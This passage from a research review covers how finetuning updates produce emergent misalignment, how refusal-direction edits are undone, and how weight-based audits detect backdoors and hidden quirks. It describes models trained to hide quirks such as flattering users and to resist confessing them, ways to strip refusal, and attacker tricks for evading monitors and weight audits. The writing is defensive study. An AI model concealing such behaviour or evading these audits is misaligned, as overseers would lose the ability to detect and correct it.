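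Misalignment did fall when they projected the persona direction out of the activations at every step of LoRA training on insecure code, then tested the model without the projection. The rate of misaligned answers dropped from 4.75% to 1.6%, but only to 4.4% when they projected out a random direction instead.

They attribute the different outcomes to the training data. They think the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code but part of a larger solution for learning openly harmful medical advice. The type of intervention may matter as much. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the medical experiment subtracted a fixed vector instead of projecting the direction out. Finetuning can overcome a fixed subtraction by learning a larger shift, but a projection removes a shift of any size. The two experiments also differed in model size and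 finetuning method, so they can't show how much each factor matters.

Changing the training data gives a more direct test of what caused a trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, began with influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example more weight would change a chosen quantity. They chose the model's activation along a persona vector p. After several simplifications, the estimate for an example becomes roughly proportional to

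p·(a − a′),

where a is the activation for the training answer and a′ is the activation for the answer the model would have given itself. An example scores highly if learning it would pull the model along p.

Kowal and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring examples from four datasets in which half the examples were harmful. Models finetuned on the remaining data had substantially lower scores for traits such as "evil". Their full method, which makes fewer simplifications, worked best, though the fastest version took only about a twentieth of the time. Retraining shows that p is useful for finding the examples responsible for a trait, but it doesn't show which part of ΔW produces the behaviour.

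### Removing one part of an update

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each adapter's reactions were written from the viewpoint of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

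Ten models answered a questionnaire that offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. Even on types of question absent from the training data, the models chose the reply for the trained belief 14–24 percentage points more often than before training. On factual questions that both could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" reactions also answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the "capable" ones.

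Because the six adapters for a model shared the same situations and training method, Wu and colleagues could split each update into three parts:

ΔW = shared part + valence part + belief-specific part.

The shared part is the average of all six updates. The valence part is the average of the updates with the same valence, minus the shared part. The belief-specific part is the remainder. Suppose one matrix entry is 5, 6 and 7 in the updates for the negative beliefs and 1, 2 and 3 in those for the positive beliefs. The overall average is 4 and the negative average is 6, so the entry of 7 splits into 4 (shared) + 2 (valence) + 1 (belief-specific).

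Wu and colleagues estimated these parts from two training seeds, then removed the belief-specific part from adapters trained with a third seed. The table shows how often a model chose the trained belief when it chose a reply of the right valence. Chance is 33.3%.

| Model | Full adapter | Own belief-specific part removed | Part for another belief of the same valence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.1% | 44.8% | 49.9% |
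| Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.8% | 46.5% | 49.6% |

Removing a model's own part eliminated about 35–40% of the excess over chance in Llama and Qwen and 20% in Gemma. Removing another belief's part had much less effect, so the drop wasn't just due to general damage to the adapter. Compared with a cosine, this is more direct evidence that a particular part of the weight delta contributes to a particular trait.

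The activation directions looked more consistent. Adapters trained on the same belief with different seeds shifted the activations in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.97–0.98. Some of this agreement probably comes from what all six adapters learned, such as replying briefly in the first person. Comparing adapters for different beliefs would show how much. When Wu and colleagues added one of these directions at a single layer of the model that had not been finetuned, it reproduced at most 30–60% of the shift in questionnaire answers, depending on the model.

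## Why removing a direction from the weights can fail

Wu and colleagues weakened a trait by removing a part of the weight delta that they had isolated by comparing adapters. A simpler edit uses the persona direction p. If an update makes a model misaligned by moving its activations along p, then deleting everything the update writes along p, which changes ΔW to ΔW − ppᵀΔW, should remove the misalignment. Nadaf tried such edits on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, and they had almost no effect. Removing the same directions from the activations during training did prevent misalignment. The directions in which a behaviour appears in the activations may therefore differ from those in which training encoded it in the weights.

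### Finding a persona subspace before finetuning

Persona directions usually come from two sets of responses with different text, so they can pick up differences in wording and subject. Nadaf avoided this by having the model read the same text under two different system prompts. The model first answered a question under a neutral system prompt. It then processed that answer, token for token, after a system prompt about a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance, and again after one about a careful and helpful writer. Nadaf averaged the residual-stream vectors over the answer's tokens for each reading and subtracted one average from the other. The answer's wording can't explain the resulting difference, but the difference reflects what the model was told about the writer, which may not match how the model itself would behave.

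Repeating this for 12 questions and 24 layers gave 288 difference vectors for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sports and code. The top four singular directions of each set formed that subject's persona subspace. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. But random subspaces are too easy a baseline, because the same procedure gave overlaps of 0.46 for contrasts in topic and 0.80 for contrasts in writing style. The combined persona and style subspaces overlapped by only 0.18, which is more informative because it suggests that the persona subspace represents more than a reckless writer's style.

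For the experiments that follow, Nadaf used a separate activation-side subspace of up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and fixed all three before finetuning any model.

Independently trained models also seem to change in similar ways. Three published model organisms, all LoRA adapters for this Qwen model, were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. On an index of how closely their activation shifts agreed, they scored 0.90, against an empirical null of 0.11 from random adapters. Adapters trained on good advice would have been a stricter baseline, because Drake and Eberstadt found that harmless finetuning can shift activations in much the same direction as harmful finetuning. Some of the agreement may therefore be unrelated to misalignment.

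### Removing and adding the subspace in activations

While finetuning the model on risky financial advice, Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the residual stream at the three layers. The projection was part of the network, so it also blocked gradients from flowing back through those directions. Nadaf then switched off the projection and tested the finetuned model as usual.

The table compares this experiment with three others. The last two rows concern the weights.

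| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | With it | With a random subspace instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out of activations during finetuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Project out of activations after finetuning | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Project out of the weight gradient | 26.7% | 26.6% | not tested |
| Keep only this part of the weight gradient | 26.7% | 11.5% | not tested |

With the projection applied during finetuning, none of 2,100 answers from three training runs was misaligned. The result also held for the extreme-sports data. Drake and Eberstadt describe a related method, concept ablation finetuning, which reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and sixfold in a Mistral model. Projecting directions out during training seems to work beyond this one model.

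The random subspace is a weak control because four random directions would carry less than 0.1% of a typical activation's energy, while the persona subspace carries much more. Removing any four high-energy directions might have interfered with finetuning, but Nadaf didn't test this.

The projection also removed the behaviour that the data was meant to teach. The finetuned model gave the kind of bad advice it was trained to give in 90% of its answers to financial questions without the projection, and in none with it. This drop isn't independent evidence, because the same alignment score determines both results, so if every answer becomes well aligned, the rate of bad financial advice must fall to zero. The projection might block misalignment, or it might block the ability to take on any bad character. Nadaf ruled out one explanation, that the projection works by removing the model's general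 assistant character. The persona directions overlap with a known direction for that character, but removing only the part of them perpendicular to that direction still reduced misalignment to zero.

The result is even harder to interpret because the projection was switched off before the tests. The model may have learned to give bad advice while the persona component was missing, and restoring the component may have reversed this. Training can compensate for an intervention on activations. This happened in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, where steering away from a persona direction raised misalignment.

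When Nadaf applied the projection to a model that was already misaligned, it removed only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17–52%). One likely reason is that later layers can write the direction back. To prevent this, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model. The number of responses that derailed fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Soligo and colleagues, whom Nadaf cites, reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 4% by removing a misalignment direction at one layer, and to 0.25% by removing it at every layer. Their direction came from a model that was already misaligned, which may have made it a better match.

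Nadaf also added the main persona direction to the original model, measuring the dose as a fraction of the typical activation length at each of the three layers. Misaligned answers rose from 0.3% at a dose of 0.15 to 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at these doses. At 0.50, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent. The direction can evidently cause misalignment, but these shifts are large, so the test doesn't establish that finetuning causes misalignment by shifting the model this far.

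### Removing the subspace from the weights

To test the weights, Nadaf trained adapters on only the attention-output and MLP-down matrices, which write to the residual stream. Combining the subspaces from the three layers gave 12 output directions. At each training step, Nadaf removed these directions from the gradient of the adapter's B matrix so that the adapter couldn't learn to write along them. Misalignment was 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it, and the model learned the financial task equally well.

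The filtered gradient may still have moved the weights slightly along the forbidden direction, because the Adam optimiser rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. Suppose the forbidden direction is (1, 2) and the filtered gradient is (2, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Adam's first step has equal size in every coordinate, so it moves along (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to (1, 2). In a similar experiment, though, Nadaf checked the final weights and found that the update had almost no component in the forbidden directions.

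The contrast between 0.0% and 26.6% doesn't isolate the difference between activations and weights, because the two experiments also differ in other ways. Projecting out the activations removes everything along those directions, including what the original weights put there, while filtering the gradient only stops the adapter from adding more. The activation experiment also adapted all seven types of matrix, compared with two in the weight experiment.

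Training with only the part of the gradient along the 12 persona directions gave 11.5% misalignment, and the model still gave the kind of bad advice it was trained on in about half its answers to financial questions. So writing along these directions can produce some misalignment, but finetuning can also produce misalignment without doing so. It is unclear whether 12 random directions would have worked as well.

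Nadaf also edited the weight deltas of the three published organisms after training. Nadaf measured the effect with a misalignment margin, which is the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length, averaged over many questions. Finetuning had raised this margin by about 30. Deleting the component along the persona directions lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.15.

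The component of each update along the persona directions made up only about 0.3% of the update's mass, too little for removing it to matter much. If mass here means energy, 12 random directions out of 5,120 would hold about 0.23%, so the persona directions held little more than chance would predict.

In another edit, Nadaf tried to remove a direction for being a misaligned assistant while preserving the model's ability to write villains and other bad characters. The edit lowered the villain margin slightly more than the misalignment margin, though the difference was within noise.

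### What re-formed after an edit

Nadaf also edited the original, well-behaved model, projecting the persona directions out of the attention-output and MLP-down matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30. Repeating the extraction on the edited model gave nearly the same direction as before, with about 97% of its squared length inside the subspace that had been projected out. Adding the persona direction to the activations began to raise the misalignment margin at the same dose as in the unedited model, then raised it about 21% more steeply. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

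This "re-formation" happened in the activations. No training took place between the edit and the second extraction, so the weights stayed the same. The edit changed only six of the model's 96 matrices of these two types, and the other 90 could still write along the persona directions.

The 97% measures only where the new direction points. If three layers each add (0, 2, 0) to the stream and an edit removes one layer's contribution, the total shrinks by a third, from (0, 6, 0) to (0, 4, 0), but still points the same way.

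The injection test isn't decisive either. It adds the persona direction directly to the residual stream, so even if an edit stopped the model from producing this direction itself, the later layers could still respond to it as before. The model also wasn't misaligned to begin with, so the test doesn't establish whether the edit would have repaired a misaligned one.

### The layers between the update and the behaviour

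Nadaf attributes the failed edits to copying an activation direction into the writing matrices without accounting for the layers in between. The toy update shows how this can go wrong. Suppose finetuning makes an early layer add w = (1, 0, 0) to the stream, and a later layer, which finetuning left unchanged, adds twice the first coordinate to the second. The total change is then (1, 2, 0). If the persona direction is p = (0, 1, 0), the activations have moved by 2 along it.

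Projecting p out of the finished activations removes this movement, but projecting it out of the early layer's update leaves that update unchanged, because w has no component along p.

To find the direction to remove from w, we have to trace p backwards through the later layer. If J is the Jacobian of the final activation with respect to the early layer's output, the movement along p is pᵀJw, which equals (Jᵀp)·w. We therefore remove Jᵀp, which here is (2, 1, 0), leaving (0.2, −0.4, 0). The later layer adds 0.4 to the second coordinate, so the total is (0.2, 0, 0), with no movement along p.

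Nadaf describes an edit of this kind, based on the gradient of the persona projection with respect to the weights, but did not build it. Even this edit might work only partly, because the Jacobian changes with the input, so no single direction will be right for every prompt.

Soligo and colleagues' results, as Nadaf reports them, support this account. In a model with a rank-one adapter, the vector the adapter wrote had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction in the activations. By layer 40 the resulting shifts had a similarity of 0.42, so the layers in between had turned the adapter's output towards the behaviour. The small initial overlap still had some effect, since removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's update reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 13%.

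If finetuning doesn't write along the persona directions, it must write along others. Nadaf looked for a weight-side subspace by combining the strongest output directions of the three organisms' updates into a set of eight. In a new finetune on narrow harmful data, these eight held about 17% of the energy of the adapter's B matrices, compared with 0.16% for eight random directions. This subspace seems to be different from the persona subspace, whose 12 directions held very little of the organisms' updates. But Nadaf didn't measure the overlap between the two, and the idea that they are two sides of one structure is an interpretation.

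It is also unclear how much the weight-side subspace has to do with misalignment. Altaf's controls showed that an update's strongest directions can depend mostly on the text and training procedure, and Nadaf didn't build a comparison subspace from harmless finetuning. When Nadaf prevented a finetune from writing along the eight directions, the misalignment margin fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. Both drops are tiny compared with the rise of about 30 in the organisms. The share of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, which could easily be noise with 700 answers in each group. The constraint did much more damage to the model's ability to write bad characters on request, lowering that margin from 9.3 to 3.5.

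These results suggest a simpler explanation, which may apply alongside Nadaf's. Blocking 8 or 12 output directions leaves more than 5,000 others, and finetuning may be able to produce similar behaviour through many of them. Editing the weight-side subspace after training would be a fairer test of whether a finished model depends on it, but Nadaf did not try this.

### Finetuning after a successful weight edit

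Removing a direction from the weights can work when the edit covers enough of the model. Glass and colleagues used the edit W − ddᵀW to remove a refusal direction d, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They removed it in full from three Llama models and used strengths that varied by layer for Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. Average refusal of harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. Applying the edit in full to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the token embedding matrix, has the same effect as projecting d out of the activations at every layer.

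They then tested whether the edit would survive ordinary further training, changing all the weights in two separate experiments. One used supervised finetuning on about 262,000 general instruction examples, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. The other used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. This table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused:

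| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised finetuning | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Refusal largely returned after supervised finetuning, to an average of 61%, but hardly changed after RLHF. This difference may not hold in general. The two experiments used different data, and RLHF used a learning rate ten times lower, so it probably changed the weights less.

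An edit that made answers shorter was more durable on average. It cut average answer length from 108 tokens to 61, and the average was 69 after supervised finetuning and 59 after RLHF. But the results varied widely between models. Supervised finetuning left the edit's effect intact in the Llama models and eliminated it in SOLAR. Glass and colleagues attribute the better durability to the training data, which contained refusals but few examples that encouraged long answers. They didn't vary the number of refusals to test this.

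To see whether finetuning had undone the edit, they compared the edit E with the later finetuning update U. The fraction reversed is

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²,

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. It would be 1 if finetuning had restored the original weights exactly. Across all 20 runs it was never above 0.0079, or 0.79%. A second measure compared the total strength with which the matrices wrote along d before and after finetuning. On average, only 0.4% of the lost strength had returned. An analyst who checked whether the edit was still in the weights would have found it almost untouched in models that had gone back to refusing.

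Glass and colleagues infer that the models recovered refusal through other pathways. Their measurements are also consistent with refusal returning along the same direction under a new condition. The original edit removed the effect d under one condition, Wᵀd. Finetuning changed what the matrices write along d by 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, and the conditions for this new writing had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the original ones. In the toy update, suppose the edit removes the rule "add u when v is present" and finetuning then adds "add u when v′ is present", with v′ perpendicular to v. The fraction reversed is zero, but the model again adds u to the stream when v′ is present. The new writing was weak compared with the original, but it could still matter if it acted mainly on harmful requests.

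Finetuning may also have taught the models to refuse anew, rather than reversing the edit's effect. Glass and colleagues take the recovery as a reversal because the same supervised finetuning barely changed refusal in unedited models, raising the average from 90% to 94%. But four of the five models already refused nearly every request, so their rates could rise only slightly. In the fifth, SOLAR, refusal rose from 60% to 79%.

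Glass and colleagues suggest that steering along d again might no longer stop the recovered refusals, but they didn't test this. If projecting d out of the finetuned model's activations made the model comply again, refusal would still depend on d. If the model kept refusing, finetuning would have restored refusal through a different direction.

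## Auditing a finetuned model from its weight delta

Glass and colleagues knew which direction to check when their models started refusing again. An auditor often has only a finetuned model and its public base model, without the training data, and wants to know whether finetuning added anything unwanted. Paul's spectral classifier needed labelled adapters for training, but the directions in ΔW can also be useful without labels.

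### An alarm built from output directions

WeightWatch, which Zhong and Raghunathan first posted in August 2025, uses these directions to monitor a model in use. It tracks 40 output directions per layer, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model. As the model processes ordinary conversations, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between each token's residual-stream activation and each direction for that layer, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. It flags later text if a similarity falls outside its recorded range by more than 0.01, then widens the range to include the new value.

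Suppose the toy update's output direction is u = (0, 1, 0), and activations on ordinary text have had cosines with u between −0.2 and 0.3. An activation of (8, 1, 0) has a cosine of 0.12, which is within that range. If a trigger phrase makes the update add (0, 6, 0), the activation becomes (8, 7, 0) and the cosine rises to 0.66, so the monitor flags the text. Nobody needs to know what u means or what the trigger is for this to work.

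The false-positive rate has a simple bound. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 texts and a new one arrives from the same source. For a single direction, all n texts are equally likely to have the highest cosine, so the new text sets a record high with probability 1/n, and a record low with the same probability. Adding these up over t directions gives a false-positive rate of at most

2t/n.

Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated their backdoor monitors on about 45,000 conversations. With 1,280 directions, the bound is 2,560/45,000, or 5.7%. The actual monitor skips the last three layers but keeps separate ranges for user and assistant tokens, which raises the bound to about 10%. With fewer than 2,560 conversations, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

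The measured false-alarm rates were much lower than the bound, averaging 0.2–0.7% on held-out conversations. In a longer run on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate stayed between about 200/n and 500/n, compared with a bound of 2,560/n. An unusual text probably falls outside the ranges of many directions at once and causes only one false alarm, but the bound counts each direction separately. The tolerance of 0.01 also lowers the measured rate.

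Even a low false-positive rate can be a burden if attacks are rare. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger, a rate of 0.5% means about 500 false alarms for each real trigger. The bound assumes that new texts resemble the old ones, so a change in how people use the model could raise the rate.

### Detecting backdoors and unlearned topics

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on Llama 2 7B models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often the monitor flagged requests containing the trigger, either from the prompt alone or by the end of the model's answer.

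| Training | Trigger | Flagged from prompt | Flagged by end of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 27% | 67% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% |
| Full finetuning | One word | 100% | 100% |
| Full finetuning | Several words together | 100% | 100% |
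| Full finetuning | Any one of several words | 93% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | One word or string | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The weak result is for a LoRA model with three alternative triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute it to the triggers "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration conversations and would have widened the normal ranges. When they trained a similar model with three rare words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts, up from 27%, but only 70% of completed answers, up from 67%. Common words therefore explain only part of the problem. Both rates for completed answers are close to two thirds, so perhaps the monitor usually missed one of the three triggers.

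The results also depend on how the test models were trained. Zhong and Raghunathan presented an earlier version at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, using fully finetuned models that were trained on a small, inconsistent dataset and often wrote incoherently. For these models, the monitor flagged only 56% of completed answers when the trigger was several words together, compared with 100% for the retrained models in the table.

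On the five models with poisoned feedback, WeightWatch did much better than two alternatives. The first, a simple monitor that flags any prompt with an unusually large activation drift, detected 12–97% of triggers, depending on the model. It also flagged 39–85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger, because ordinary safety training had changed the activations on those prompts too. Measuring each direction separately can distinguish the changes caused by safety training from those caused by a trigger. The second, BEAT, checks whether text stops the model from refusing a harmful request placed beside it. It detected at most 32% of triggers at a false-positive rate of 2%. BEAT had better results in its original tests, but those measured false positives on 100 short prompts, while Zhong and Raghunathan's conversations included jailbreak attempts and long instructions.

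Subtracting the base model's weights was also important. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the finetuned weights instead of ΔW, the monitor still caught every trigger in two of the five models, but in two others it caught only 6–7% of triggered prompts, even at a false-positive rate of about 10%.

A flag doesn't establish that a backdoor works. In the fully finetuned models, the backdoors matured after about 250 training steps, but the monitor already flagged every one-word trigger at step 100. The model may have learned to process the trigger differently from other words before it learned the backdoor behavior. Made-up words such as "FloatWind" might also produce unusual activations in any model. Testing equally rare words that weren't triggers would show how much of the detection is due to rarity.

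The method also works on some models that have undergone unlearning, which is finetuning meant to remove knowledge of a topic. The monitor flagged 91% of answers to questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of answers to harmful questions in another, but only 36% of answers about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a third. Zhong and Raghunathan also recovered some of the suppressed content, so unlearning had hidden at least part of that content instead of erasing it.

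### What ordinary conversations reveal about OLMo, Qwen and Llama

The same directions can help an auditor who has no particular threat in mind. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they took ten conversations from near the top of its range and ten from near the bottom, and GPT-5.1 summarised what each group had in common in at most ten words. They then counted how many directions had summaries containing certain keywords:

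| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Mathematics or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Translation | 37 | 86 | 24 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Politics | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The high emoji count suggested that Qwen uses emoji more often than OLMo or Llama, which Zhong and Raghunathan believe nobody had documented. They compared the three models on 50 prompts that could suit an emoji, such as a request for a birthday message. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The counts correctly picked out Qwen but did not show the large difference between OLMo and Llama.

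The individual summaries are weaker evidence than the totals suggest. One of Qwen's emoji directions has a summary about final tokens that are "ordinary multilingual words, characters, or emojis", and one of its political directions is mostly about programming. Random directions would have extreme conversations too, so repeating the count with random directions would show how many matches to expect by chance.

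OLMo's finetuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the counts with samples of 3,000 examples from each of its two finetuning datasets. Requests for Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of the examples but had three directions. Political content made up 2–4% and had none, while marketing made up 4–6% and had two. Mathematics made up 5–8% and had 15. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and point out that OLMo solved only 8.5% of problems on a school mathematics test. This might explain the low count for mathematics, but not the counts for politics and marketing. The counts can help an auditor decide what to test next, but they aren't a reliable estimate of what was in the training data.

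This kind of audit also can't find a behaviour that never appears in the conversations. If none of the million texts contains a backdoor's trigger, none of the extremes will show the backdoor. The live monitor might catch the trigger when someone first uses it, but by then the model is already deployed.

### Reading output directions as words

One way to avoid this is to translate the output directions into tokens without running any conversations. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They took the top four output directions from each writing matrix. For each direction and its negative, they ranked about 72,600 tokens by how strongly it pointed to them.

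Besides using the plain logit lens, they tried multiplying u by an average Jacobian from that layer to the last one before reading off the tokens, to account for the layers in between. The best version, the J++-lens, averages the Jacobian within groups of similar activations and gives more weight to the groups that produce sensible readings on unrelated test questions. Its top ten tokens included a word related to the backdoor in 11 of 12 settings.

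In one of these settings, a trigger made the model mention whales in otherwise normal answers. The J++-lens ranked "whale" first, followed by uninformative entries such as "the" and "for". The logit lens ranked its first whale-related word 28th. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored the methods using target words they had chosen in advance. An auditor couldn't do that, but would probably notice "whale" in the J++-lens list.

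They then trained a second version of this backdoor with a penalty on whale-related words in answers to prompts without the trigger. When they read the average activation drift on ordinary text with the logit lens, the highest-ranked whale-related word fell from 131st to 13,983rd. With the J++-lens on the weights, a whale-related word still ranked first. Reading the weights therefore has a clear advantage when someone has trained a model to behave normally on ordinary text.

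The advantage disappears if the attacker targets the weights instead. Reordering an MLP's hidden units, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes ΔW large in every direction. If the attacker trains only the matrices that read from the residual stream, the matrices that write to it don't change. Methods based on activations or outputs still worked against both attacks. Zhong and Raghunathan note that an auditor could detect the reordering from the unusually large weight difference, though this wouldn't reveal what the reordering was hiding.

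Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Whale-related words didn't rank highly in the control for the whale backdoor. But for a LoRA backdoor that switched off refusal, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. Those words show a change in how the model refuses, which a harmless finetune could also cause.

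### Searching for the input that activates an update

An auditor can also look for a behavior's trigger instead of its effect, since the input directions of the matrices that read from the residual stream may help identify the trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the change in early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores were nearly useless. Two unrelated, harmless finetunes of the same base model gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the ranking reflects the base model. Khilar therefore compared each token's score s with its scores in several harmless finetunes, using

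z = (s − mean of the harmless scores) / (their standard deviation).

Suppose one token scores 12 in the suspect model and averages 11.5 in harmless models, with a standard deviation of 1, so its z-score is 0.5. Another token scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8 in the harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z-score is 5. The second token is much more suspicious despite its lower raw score.

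With this correction, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token was "ledger". The method never runs the suspect model, but it needs harmless finetunes of the same base model. The models are small and the task was artificial, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large model.

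When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time, so the backdoor did not depend on those weights. An attacker could also hide the trigger from the method, without weakening the backdoor, by adding the detection score to the training loss as a penalty. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested their own trigger search on a control model that had seen the trigger during training but always gave normal answers. The search ranked the trigger as highly for this model as for the backdoored one. An auditor who finds a suspicious token therefore still has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

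### Undisclosed concepts in image adapters

People who share LoRA adapters for image generators don't always disclose what the adapters depict, which may be a real person or a copyrighted character. In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that reveal the hidden concept. Image generation is slow, but some of the adapted matrices receive only the encoded prompt, so one can calculate how well a prompt matches their input directions without generating an image.

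Their method has two stages:

1. Score words and phrases by how closely their representations align with the top two input directions of each of these matrices, then combine and mutate the best ones to build high-scoring prompts.
2. Generate images from a shortlist with and without the adapter, and choose a prompt whose images are consistent, resemble those from other shortlisted prompts, and differ from the base model's.

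They measured success by the cosine distance between CLIP embeddings of the resulting images and of images of the true concept, where 0 is a perfect match. The average distance was 0.114 in their main comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The best alternative that also had no information about the concept scored 0.383, and a method that had example images of the concept scored 0.183. For an adapter trained on the video game character Chun-Li, the winning prompt included "chunli".

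Replacing the strongest input directions in the search shows how much the weights contributed. The distance rose to 0.334 with two random directions per matrix, and to 0.398 with the two weakest directions of the update. The strongest input directions therefore carry information about the subject of these adapters. This comparison is better evidence than plausible names alone because it changed only the directions.

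The method succeeded partly because the triggers were readable. Qiu and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on the same images, using captions with a person's name for one and a meaningless string for the other. The average distance was 0.129 with names and 0.252 with meaningless strings, the latter close to their limit of 0.3 for a match. They also tried to make the search harder by spreading the update more evenly over its directions during training, but this hid the concept in only 4% of the adapters that could still produce it.

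The method looks for one main concept per adapter, so it could miss others. Qiu and colleagues warn that failing to find a concept doesn't mean an adapter is harmless. Most of the adapters learned a single subject, which is probably easier to find than a subtle behaviour in a language model.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

An auditor can also remove most of the directions, rather than interpret them, and ask the remaining model about itself. The main test of this approach used models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of finetuned language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, or quirks, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each quirk in two ways, with documents that described it or with chat transcripts that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train the models not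 to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

Rank-one truncation replaces each matrix's update with its largest singular component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. Researchers asked each truncated model 15 questions inviting it to disclose its quirk, then gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses about what the quirk was. At least one guess was correct for 85–98% of the document-trained models and 18–38% of the transcript-trained ones.

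For comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator, a language model, found the quirk 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the suspect. Their best tool, which had the suspect complete a varied set of unfinished texts, raised this to 58.0%. The difference between these results and the truncation study's isn't all due to truncation, because their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5 and didn't have the base model. Their figures are also for Llama 3.3 70B, while the truncation study's example adapter comes from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

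The proposed explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the quirk lies in the first singular component and the training against confession lies in the weaker ones. Most of the updates in the example adapter had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so a few directions plausibly account for most of each update's effect. But the SVD gives no reason to expect the quirk and the training against confession to fall into separate components.

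For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the quirk and the resistance to confession as separate adapters, then added them together. If the quirk's update were 3uvᵀ and the other were 2u′v′ᵀ, with u perpendicular to u′ and v to v′, truncating the sum to its first component would keep only the quirk. If the second update were 4u′v′ᵀ, truncation would keep only the resistance to confession. If the directions overlapped, the first component would mix the two. Comparing the first component with each original adapter would show which case applies.

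The size of the updates may also help explain why the training data mattered so much. The document-trained quirks came from 40,000 documents and the others from 6,000 transcripts, with the same learning rate and batch size. Training took about 5,000 steps on the documents and 750 on the transcripts, so the document-trained quirk may have been the larger part of the sum.

The models' ability to describe their own quirks probably matters too. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5%. A model that had never learned to describe its quirk would rarely confess it, even if truncation perfectly removed the training against confession. Quirks that appear only in particular situations, such as writing flawed reward functions, were also harder to find than those visible in ordinary conversation.

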